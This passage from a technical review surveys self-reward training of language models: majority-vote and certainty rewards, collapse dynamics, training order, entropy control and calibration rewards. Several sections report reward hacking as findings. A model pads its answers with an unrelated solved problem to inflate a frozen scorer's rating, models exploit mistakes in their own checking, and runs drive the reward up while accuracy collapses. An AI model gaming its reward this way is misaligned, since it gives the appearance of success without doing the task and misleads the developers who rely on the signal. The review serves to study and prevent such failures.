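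Training settings affected when the model collapsed. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but with eight or fewer it did not collapse during a full pass through the data. More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also make each update push more consistently towards the same answer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Updating the model after every problem instead of every 64 led to collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards from an outdated version of the model.

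When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data. Their claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong, because the timing depends heavily on the starting checkpoint, and one distilled model kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for its whole run.

The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, while answer probability drove the model to very short responses. Both rewards based on entropy (the negative token entropy and the average log probability) led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict, which lowers the average uncertainty per token. The short responses and the repetition both increased the model's certainty in ways unrelated to the question.

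*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four certainty-based rewards on programming problems and, as in mathematics, found early benefits followed by a growing risk of reinforcing wrong solutions. The paper suggests adding a few true labels.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the cause. It compares training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked. Performance with the unmasked majority-vote labels rose and then fell rapidly, while masking kept it stable. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels had been declining steadily before the sharp drop, which is consistent with a feedback loop in which the model's wrong answers become labels that train it to make more mistakes. Masking requires knowing which labels are wrong, so the experiment helps identify the cause but doesn't offer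 a way to train without true labels.

He and colleagues tested whether self-reward can correct a mistake on the problem it trains on. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 MATH-500 problems in separate runs, rewarding average log probability. The model's most likely response went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, training only made the model surer of what it already preferred.

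### Why wrong labels can still improve a model

TTRL beat the original model's majority vote, which it couldn't have done if self-reward only sharpened each answer separately. Wilson and colleagues point out that all questions in a batch share one update. In the Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output, so a wrong label has little effect on its own question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the full update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

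The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction as one another. Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then measured the cosine between the resulting update and the update from true labels, corrected for sampling noise. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1, while flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. Errors from majority voting had an effect similar to random flips, with a cosine of 0.997. The cosine for Intuitor's reward was 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length, which suggests that part of its problem is a general length bias.

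This is encouraging for mathematics, where mistakes tend to be specific to a problem, but less so for factual questions, where a widespread misconception can cause related mistakes on many questions.

The agreement between the two kinds of label also holds only for single updates, not whole runs. After 20 steps with majority-vote labels, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, measured by a 64-sample vote, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2%. With true labels, it had risen to 84.5%. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors from majority voting added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, so they share a small component that could matter a lot in a long training run.

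### Why large training sets collapse together

He et al. trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority-vote rewards on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed, and this difference held across three random seeds. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model trained on each problem 600 times in the 32-problem run but about 38 times in the 512-problem run. Considering each problem separately can't explain why runs on the larger sets collapsed despite far less training per problem.

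Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on shared parameters. In his simplest model, each of N questions has two possible answers, A and B, and the log odds of A on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects all of them, with strength λ. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain format or number. Training with a majority-vote reward changes the log odds on average by an amount proportional to

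F(zᵢ) ÷ N + λ² × (average of F over all questions),

where F is the push towards a question's current leading answer. With three rollouts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A. The term for the question's own parameter shrinks as N grows, because each question comes up less often. The shared term doesn't, because every question contributes to v.

If half the questions lean towards A and half towards B, their pushes on v cancel at first. Suppose sampling noise then moves v slightly towards A. While the questions are still undecided, those leaning towards A push harder and those leaning towards B push less hard, so the imbalance grows. With three rollouts, it grows as long as p is between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks outside that range. A larger training set keeps questions undecided for longer, which gives the shared push more time to flip the ones that leaned towards B. The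 model then answers A to every question, the reward reaches 1, and accuracy falls to chance.

The critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × ln[F_max ÷ F_start]),

where δ is the size of the imbalance that noise creates, F_max is the largest value of F, and F_start is its value at the initial confidence. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.62, the critical number was about 536. Doubling λ cuts it to roughly a quarter. Models that started with a confidence above 0.79 never collapsed in the simulations, even with ten times more training. The figure of 536 is close to the boundary that He and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence of the chosen λ, which Ding didn't measure in any language model.

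Ding then tested the theory on a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that read six digits and judged whether the first three added up to more than the last three. In one version, he removed the shared direction by making the output change sign whenever the two halves swapped places. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed, but 335 of 336 runs did when he added a strong shared direction back. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

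The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Its predictions from the initial network matched the usual outcome in 71% of settings, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. The theory predicted that one confident network would almost never collapse, but 17 of its 42 runs did. These errors arose partly because the links between questions, which the theory treats as fixed, changed during training in some networks.

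Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced. The bonus stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance because the network learned some other rule unrelated to the task. A balanced mix of answers therefore doesn't show that training is going well.

The experiment used two possible answers and no pretrained language model, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any particular threshold. Hwang and colleagues found interactions between questions in real language models. When 64 questions shared the same trained weights, the answer that initially led won 68% of the time, compared with 83% without sharing. The small common component that Wilson and colleagues measured also fits this account, because a shared parameter could amplify that kind of bias over many steps.

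### Brief adaptation on small sets

He et al. conclude that self-reward is safe for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to a small set of questions it has to answer. Their main evidence is a training run on 40 problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, and the model didn't collapse.

A harder test used 32 problems on which the base model's majority vote was wrong, and accuracy on the AMC and AIME problems still improved. This may be because small training sets change the model less overall. After 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems.

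These results support the defence on accuracy but not on confidence. On the 32 hard problems, the majority label was always wrong after the first 100 steps, while agreement kept rising towards 1. The model became nearly certain of wrong answers on the problems it trained on, and in test-time training those are the problems whose answers the developer needs. If a model ends up at 68% accuracy and gives the same answer nearly every time it is asked a question, its agreement will exceed its accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Agreement measured before the adaptation will be a better guide to which answers need checking than agreement measured afterwards.

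A set of 128 problems isn't safe in general either, because that number comes from one model, one dataset and 600 training steps. In Ding's theory, the limit depends on how strongly the questions affect each other and how confident the model is at the start. One of his small networks collapsed in most runs with only 64 questions. A developer who tries this should keep the set small, save the original checkpoint and stop as soon as accuracy on separate labelled questions begins to fall.

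### Letting a model check its own answers

Self-verification uses the model's own judgment of its finished answer as the reward. It resembles P(True), but gives the model a list of conditions to check. He et al. tried it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A correct expression is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic.

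Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 of these puzzles. Both became more accurate with self-verification than with a reward for average log probability. Around step 200, the reward's accuracy dropped as the models learned to exploit mistakes in the checking. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the models' true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model did even better, improving from above 60% to above 80%. It also worked with both checking prompts tested, whereas the base version worked with only one.

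Countdown is close to the best case for this method. A short program could check every answer perfectly, so self-verification isn't needed there. On a question of fact, checking often takes the same knowledge as answering, so a model that has learned something false will probably mark its own wrong answer correct. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. When a developer can run the code, check the proof or compute the result, that check is a better reward than the model's rating of its own answer.

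### Warning signs during training

The reward rises in both healthy and collapsing runs, so it doesn't help detect a collapse. The table lists more informative signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | Does it require labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while accuracy on labelled questions falls | Training reinforces wrong answers | Yes |
| Majority answers on the training questions become less accurate | Wrong answers are producing more wrong labels | Yes |
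| Responses become much shorter | The reward favours brevity, as answer probability does | No |
| Responses repeat words or phrases | The reward averages certainty over tokens | No |
| Unrelated questions get the same answer | A shared preference has taken over | No |

The gap between reward and accuracy can widen well before a collapse. In the runs by Wilson and colleagues, it grew from 0.09 to 0.15 within 20 steps of majority-vote training, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 when the model trained on true labels. Over part of the same period, the share of responses from which software could extract an answer fell from 84% to 75%, although the majority answers were no less accurate. Tracking how often extraction fails is therefore also worthwhile, and it doesn't require labels.

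Checks without labels can catch only the more obvious failures. A model trained by majority voting can get worse slowly, with no obvious change in the length or style of its answers, and Ding's balanced networks gave varied answers that were right no more often than chance. A developer therefore needs some labelled questions, kept out of the training set, even for label-free training. A few hundred are enough to detect a serious decline. With 300 questions, if one answer in ten switches between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points, so a fall of five points would be noticeable.

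## In what order to train, and which checkpoint to take the signal from

A developer who wants to train a model on its own probabilities has to decide whether to do so before or after reinforcement learning on labels or preferences, and whether to take the probabilities from the model in training or from an earlier, frozen copy. The two choices are separate, because a copy saved before RLVR can still label questions after RLVR has finished.

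### How the starting model affects self-reward

He et al. trained pairs of related models with the same majority-vote reward on the same mathematics problems. The reward accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a reasoning model's solutions, stayed above 0.8. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. A version with supervised fine-tuning improved at first and collapsed later.

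This seems to favour running self-reward after fine-tuning, but the two Qwen models differ in more than fine-tuning. DeepSeek built its distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining, not on the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a wider comparison by He and colleagues, the mathematical base model was also stable, while the general model's instruction-tuned version reached full agreement by step 180, much like its base. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that, of the models tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable under majority voting. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps with a self-certainty reward. For Qwen, knowledge of mathematics probably matters more for stability than whether the model has been fine-tuned.

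The Llama results fit the simple explanation better. The base model collapsed first, then a version with more mathematical training, then the SFT version, and finally the instruction-tuned version.

These results don't show what happens after heavy RLVR. The distilled model imitated a teacher trained with reinforcement learning but had no such training itself. The other fine-tuned models had mostly learned from example conversations and preferences. A long RLVR run concentrates a model's answers much more, which could change how the model responds to self-reward.

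### A short self-reward run as a test

He and colleagues use the collapse to test which model is worth training. Their Model Collapse Step is the step of a majority-vote run at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy counts a wrong answer that gets no reward as correctly rewarded, so it can fall that low only if nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

In tests by He and colleagues on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, models that collapsed later generally gained more on the 2024 AIME from ordinary RLVR with true labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between its success rates with one attempt and with 256. To reduce the compute needed for the test, they updated the model after every problem, which speeds up collapse but roughly preserves the ranking of models. The seven runs took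 662 steps in total and about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full RLVR runs on all seven models.

The sample is only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between these two groups, in which case the test would be poor at choosing between two similar checkpoints. The AIME also has few questions.

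He et al. say the test needs no true labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with true labels. A developer without them could watch for the reward reaching 1, though this wouldn't distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. The test predicts gains in accuracy, but a model that gains a lot of accuracy may still end up badly calibrated.

### How too much supervised fine-tuning can spoil the start

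Developers often begin reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint with the best single-answer accuracy. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where this rule selects the worst checkpoint. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each checkpoint the same 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over three random seeds. Pass@10 is the chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts. The last column comes from a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

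| SFT passes | Token entropy before GRPO (nats) | Single-answer accuracy before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 0.806 | 0.663 → 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 0.750 | 0.660 → 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 0.671 | 0.655 → 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 0.608 | 0.675 → 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 0.481 | 0.700 → 0.553 |

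Aphale and Liu explain the failure by the lack of variety among rollouts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g rollouts is

p(1 − p) × (g − 1) ÷ g,

and the chance that all g rewards are the same, so that GRPO learns nothing from the group, is

(1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ.

A group of eight rollouts gives no signal if all eight fail. The chance of this is 19% when accuracy is 18.7%, and it reaches 50% when accuracy is 8.3%. In one run from the 5.8-pass checkpoint, accuracy fell to 2% by step 200, and at that accuracy about 85% of groups give no signal. Doubling the number of rollouts only halves the accuracy at which most groups give no signal.

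This is a better explanation of why the run didn't recover than of why its accuracy fell. The 5.8-pass checkpoint started with the highest accuracy and therefore, by the formula, the most reward variance, so something else must have lowered its accuracy first. Average accuracy also overstates how many groups carry a signal, because problems differ in difficulty. If the model never solves half of the problems and solves the others 37.4% of the time, its average is 18.7%, but 51% of groups carry no signal.

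The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 5.8-pass checkpoint came last in both evaluations, but it trailed the best checkpoint by 0.325 in the evaluation during training and by only 0.09 in the evaluation with 128 samples. GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints in the 128-sample evaluation.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such reversal. Its accuracy before GRPO was between 35% and 41%, far above the 8.3% threshold, and after GRPO all four checkpoints had a pass@10 between 0.84 and 0.89. Extra SFT is therefore most dangerous for a model that still fails most of its training problems.

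### The entropy screen

Aphale and Liu propose flagging any SFT checkpoint whose average next-token entropy is below 0.18 nats before starting reinforcement learning. They would also stop a GRPO run if its entropy fell by more than half between steps 10 and 150, which saves 62.5% of a 400-step run. Across the 15 Qwen runs, the best pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy before GRPO, −0.75 with single-answer accuracy, and +0.82 with entropy at step 10.

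The ordering is more useful than the threshold, which Aphale and Liu fitted to the same Qwen runs. The threshold flags the 1.9-pass checkpoint, which did best in the evaluation with 128 samples. In the seed they used to set the threshold, it also fails to flag the 3.8-pass checkpoint, which came second to last. If a checkpoint has low entropy, I would also try an earlier one and use a short GRPO run to choose between them.

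Raising the entropy afterwards didn't help. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability on every token, to the 5.8-pass checkpoint. Its single-answer accuracy rose to 60%, but its best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 0.527 to 0.214. A KL penalty also made the results worse. They tested each method at one strength with one seed, so other settings might work.

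### Why a confident start can look stable

A model with very low answer entropy may survive self-reward for a long time because it barely changes. If a wrong answer has probability 0.95 and the right one has 0.05, about two thirds of groups of eight are unanimous, so neither true labels nor a majority vote teaches the model anything from them. In another 28% of groups, exactly one rollout is right. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

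| Reward | The one right rollout | Each of the seven wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| True label | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Majority vote | −2.65 | +0.38 |

True labels would slowly correct the mistake, but the majority vote removes what is left of the right answer. This doesn't look like a collapse, because the reward starts close to 1 and stays there, the responses look normal, and accuracy hardly moves. If such a model is right on 70% of questions, its reward accuracy will also stay near 70%, so it would score as an excellent candidate on the Model Collapse Step. Similarly, in Ding's simulations, models that started with a confidence above 0.79 never collapsed.

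This could easily happen after heavy RLVR, though no one seems to have tested it directly. The distilled Qwen model must have stayed stable for another reason, because its majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, so its rollouts still gave different answers. Before a self-reward run, a developer should count how many groups are already unanimous. If most are, the model can learn little from the run, and a stable reward isn't evidence that the run is safe.

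### Frozen labels and frozen scores

Training on the current model's votes creates a loop in which new mistakes become new labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, broke the loop by having the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vote once on every training question and storing the answers. Training on these stored labels stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as training on the current model's votes. On the harder of their datasets, accuracy with the current model's votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply.

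The opposite happened in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced Intuitor and compared training on self-certainty computed by the current model with training on self-certainty computed by the frozen base model. Around step 100, the model trained on the frozen model's score learned to raise it by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its answers. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed, while training on the current model's score remained stable.

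These results are compatible because a stored label doesn't depend on what the new model writes, so the model can earn the reward only by giving the stored answer. A frozen scorer rates each new response, so training can push the model toward text that the scorer overrates. Updating the scorer doesn't permanently solve this, since *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that self-certainty from the current model also collapsed in longer runs.

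Stored labels have a cost, which is that they keep all of the base model's mistakes and can't improve along with the model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise in which the labels come from a teacher that slowly follows the model:

teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model,

where the formula applies to the weights and α rises towards 1, so the teacher changes less and less. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this method scored 80.8% on MATH-500, against 79.8% for ordinary majority voting and 82.6% for true labels. It was also ahead of majority voting on the AMC (53.5% against 49.1%) but behind on the 2024 AIME (14.5% against 15.8%). The accuracy gains are modest, so the main attraction is stability. *RoiRL* (2025) generates and scores answers in separate rounds instead of continuously, and reports better results than TTRL on small models.

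All of these labels still come from the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues make the same point about a range of newer safeguards for majority voting. Freezing the source stops the errors from growing but doesn't remove the ones already there.

### Whose answers the confidence describes

A model saved before reinforcement learning may be better calibrated than the trained model, but its confidence is about its own answers. Suppose the saved model answers 12 in six of ten samples, 15 in three and 20 in one. If the trained model answers 15, the relevant confidence is the saved model's 0.3 for 15, not its 0.6 for 12. But the evidence that base models are calibrated mostly concerns their most common answer, so a developer would have to check whether answers at 0.3 are right 30% of the time.

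The trained model may also have learned to solve problems that the frozen model usually got wrong. If the frozen model gave the correct answer in only one sample out of twenty, it will assign that answer a low probability, which makes the trained model's correct answer look doubtful. The frozen model's probabilities are therefore the worst signal on the questions where reinforcement learning helped most.

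A frozen model is better suited to filtering questions, because the developer can keep each label together with the model's confidence in it. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of their training problems on which the base model's answers were most consistent. Training with self-reward on this subset ran for three passes without collapsing and did about as well as training with true labels on the full set. The filter probably works partly by selecting easy problems, which limits what the model can learn from them.

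Suppose a developer wants to label questions from a set of 1,000. The trained model is right on 650 but gives every answer with the same confidence, so any 300 of its labels would contain about 105 errors. The frozen model is right on only 500, but its 300 most confident answers contain only 45 errors. The trained model is then better if every question needs a label, and the frozen model is better if the developer can discard most of the questions. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to find out which model is better for the developer's purpose.

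### Labels from pretrained models

The best evidence that a model can supply useful labels before any post-training comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable. It maximizes

α × Σ ln P(label of example i | all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

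where α sets the weight of predictability. A contradiction might be two different answers to one question that are both marked true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It accepts every change that improves the score and sometimes accepts ones that don't.

On TruthfulQA, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on the method's labels, compared with 92.0% with true labels and 81.9% with labels from GPT-4o, a post-trained model. On a test of which response is more helpful and harmless, the method's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o's labels and 65.5% for human annotators' labels.

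The advantage may come entirely from labelling the examples together, as Wen and colleagues did in their search. GPT-4o labelled each example separately by majority vote, and it is also a different model. Wen and colleagues didn't run their search on a post-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show that post-training made GPT-4o a worse source of labels.

Wen and colleagues also had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. So labels from before reinforcement learning can support a large run afterwards, but they can only capture the distinction that is already salient in the pretrained model. When the researchers preferred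 poems that mention the sun, without telling the model, the method did no better than chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use a pretrained model for such searches. It proves that the best prior is the one closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution that generated the data, and argues that a pretrained model is the closest available. Reinforcement learning generally moves a model away from that distribution. But the guarantee is only a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so a post-trained model could still do better on a particular task.

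### Rewards from the probability of a known answer

A developer who has reference answers but no program that can grade free text can use the model's probabilities to grade it. The developer lets the model reason, replaces its final answer with the reference answer, and rewards the reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. The main difference from self-reward is that a confident wrong answer receives little reward.

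*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced one version, VeriFree, which uses the model's probability for the whole reference answer as the reward. If a model gives the reference a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning, an exact-match check would reward a sampled answer 30% of the time, while VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 directly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the two rewards are therefore equal in expectation when there is only one correct answer. VeriFree thus favours certainty just as much as ordinary RLVR does and doesn't protect against overconfidence. It also gives correct paraphrases too little credit.

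*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a synonym lowers one token's probability from 0.05 to 0.01 and leaves the other two at 0.7 and 0.9, the product falls by 80%, but the mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. Replacing the mean with the product cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning.

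Yu and colleagues tested whether this score ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, as a reward must. On general questions, its AUROC against human judgements was about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a trained verifier model and 0.61 for a rule-based check. The test used only 50 questions from each of two datasets. Also, Qwen2.5 models computed the scores from another model's responses, so the result doesn't show how well a model scores its own reasoning after a long RLVR run.

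During training, both methods take the probabilities from the current model. Neither paper seems to compare this with using a frozen scorer. The Intuitor result is a reason for caution about using one, since it would again have to rate new text. The reference answer should make a frozen scorer harder to exploit than self-certainty, but how much harder is an open question.

### A reasonable order, without a controlled test

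There appears to be no published experiment that gives one model the same stages in different orders and measures calibration at the end. He and colleagues varied the starting model, and Aphale and Liu varied the amount of SFT. The following order is therefore an inference from indirect evidence:

1. Stop SFT early enough that sampled answers still differ, and keep several checkpoints.
2. Before reinforcement learning, sample the chosen checkpoint on all the training questions. Store its answers and its agreement on each, and keep the weights.
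3. Run RLVR with true checks wherever they exist. For other questions, add the stored labels with high agreement, if they prove accurate on a labelled sample.
4. Use the current model's confidence as a reward only in short runs, and stop when accuracy on separate labelled questions falls.
5. Measure confidence again after the last stage, since none of these steps keeps the final model calibrated.

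The main reason to collect labels before RLVR is that collecting them doesn't change the model. A full self-reward stage before RLVR would use more informative probabilities than one afterwards, but would also reduce the variety that RLVR needs. The best argument for waiting is that RLVR makes the majority answers more accurate. A developer can get some of that benefit by relabelling the questions with the trained model and hand-checking a sample of those where the two checkpoints disagree.

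A proper test would start from one SFT checkpoint and compare self-reward before RLVR, self-reward after RLVR, RLVR with stored labels added, and RLVR alone, using equal compute and several seeds for each. It would have to report AUROC and calibration error along with accuracy, because two training orders could produce models that are equally accurate but differ greatly in how useful their confidence is.

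## Keeping calibration during reinforcement learning and restoring it afterwards

A developer who needs usable confidence estimates from the final model can change the training or correct the estimates afterwards. Different methods improve different confidence signals. If training has left the model no more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, simple rescaling afterwards can't fix that.

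### Keeping entropy up

The obvious way to prevent entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but a fixed bonus is hard to tune because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy climb quickly. Jin and colleagues therefore used an adaptive bonus. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before training and used that value as a floor. When entropy is below the floor, the bonus applies and its coefficient grows by a fixed amount each step. When entropy is above the floor, the bonus is off and the coefficient shrinks. In their run, entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor.

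They also trained the same model under five clipping settings. Each percentage is how far a batch of data can move a token's probability before clipping cuts off the gradient.

| Setting | Upward limit | Downward limit | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher upper limit | 28% | 20% | Rose |
| No clipping | None | None | Fell, but stayed above the three settings below |
| Tighter lower limit | 20% | 12% | Fell less than with the default |
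| Default | 20% | 20% | Collapsed |
| Looser lower limit | 20% | 28% | Collapsed most |

A loose lower limit lets training push the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong answers closer to zero, which concentrates the distribution further. Making more updates on each batch deepens the collapse under the default limits, but it made entropy rise faster under the higher upper limit.

Raising the upper clipping limit has little effect when a developer makes only one update per batch, because the model's probabilities are still too close to those that produced the data for clipping to matter. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *STARE* and propose a method that also works with one update per batch. It gives extra weight to the rarest tokens in successful rollouts when average entropy drops below a target, and stops when entropy recovers. The method held entropy near the target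 for more than 5,000 steps in 7-billion-parameter models.

A developer can also wait until entropy collapses and then return to an earlier checkpoint. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that does research on the web with up to 75 rounds of tool use. A model should become more certain as it learns, so they intervene only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. They then restore the last checkpoint from before the collapse, along with the optimizer's state, and continue with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Because both settings changed together, the experiment doesn't show which one helped.

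None of these controls tests whether the model is uncertain about the right questions. Suppose a model answers two equally large sets of two-answer questions, and its preferred answer is right 90% of the time on the first set and 50% on the second. If its confidence is 0.9 on the first set and 0.5 on the second, it is calibrated and its average entropy is 0.51 nats. If the two confidences are swapped, the average entropy is the same, but the model is more confident on the set where it is less accurate.

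Preserving token entropy doesn't ensure that final answers stay varied, as the ProRL and DAPO models showed. The best evidence that controlling entropy helps calibration comes from a comparison by Jin and colleagues, who varied the entropy bonus but not the clipping limits.

### How GRPO's normalization distorts forecasts

GRPO's division by the standard deviation mainly changes how much weight each question gets when the reward is right-or-wrong, but it can reverse the direction of training when the reward is for accurate probabilities.

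Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Half the rollouts in a group forecast 0.7 and the other half forecast 0.9, and each rollout's reward is the negative of its Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, undivided | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
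| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast has the higher average reward, and the advantages favour it before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. After the division, the rare, large loss counts no more than the frequent, small gain, so GRPO favours 0.9. It also favours the higher of any other two forecasts in this example, so training keeps moving the forecast towards 1.

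*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this overconfidence in models that predict random outcomes, on synthetic data and on real biological experiments. Removing GRPO's division fixed it. Models trained with two other algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), were well calibrated. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide. In an example from Tang and colleagues, who use RLOO for their agent, rewards of 0.80 and 0.30 become advantages of ±0.50, while two rewards 0.02 apart become ±0.02. GRPO would turn both pairs into ±1. A developer who puts any reward for confidence into GRPO should therefore remove the division.

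### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model ends each rollout with a stated confidence q. The reward is

v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

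If an answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, reporting a confidence q of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.20. The penalty is zero when q equals p, which leaves an average reward of p², and this is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting p as its confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model's stated confidence on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

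| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved both this ranking and the calibration, and the better ranking carried over to other subjects. ECE was near perfect on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other subjects, which is too high for a system that uses stated confidence as a probability. HotpotQA with missing paragraphs is also a favourable test, because a model can often notice that the evidence isn't there. With mathematical training questions, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to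 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. RLCR also has the model discuss its uncertainty before giving a number, which more than doubles the length of its responses. When Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the same instructions, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its responses were nearly as short as the RLVR model's, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's.

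### Does honesty cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, the accuracy and calibration gradients of a combined reward partly oppose each other. They assume that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises average confidence, which is already too high.

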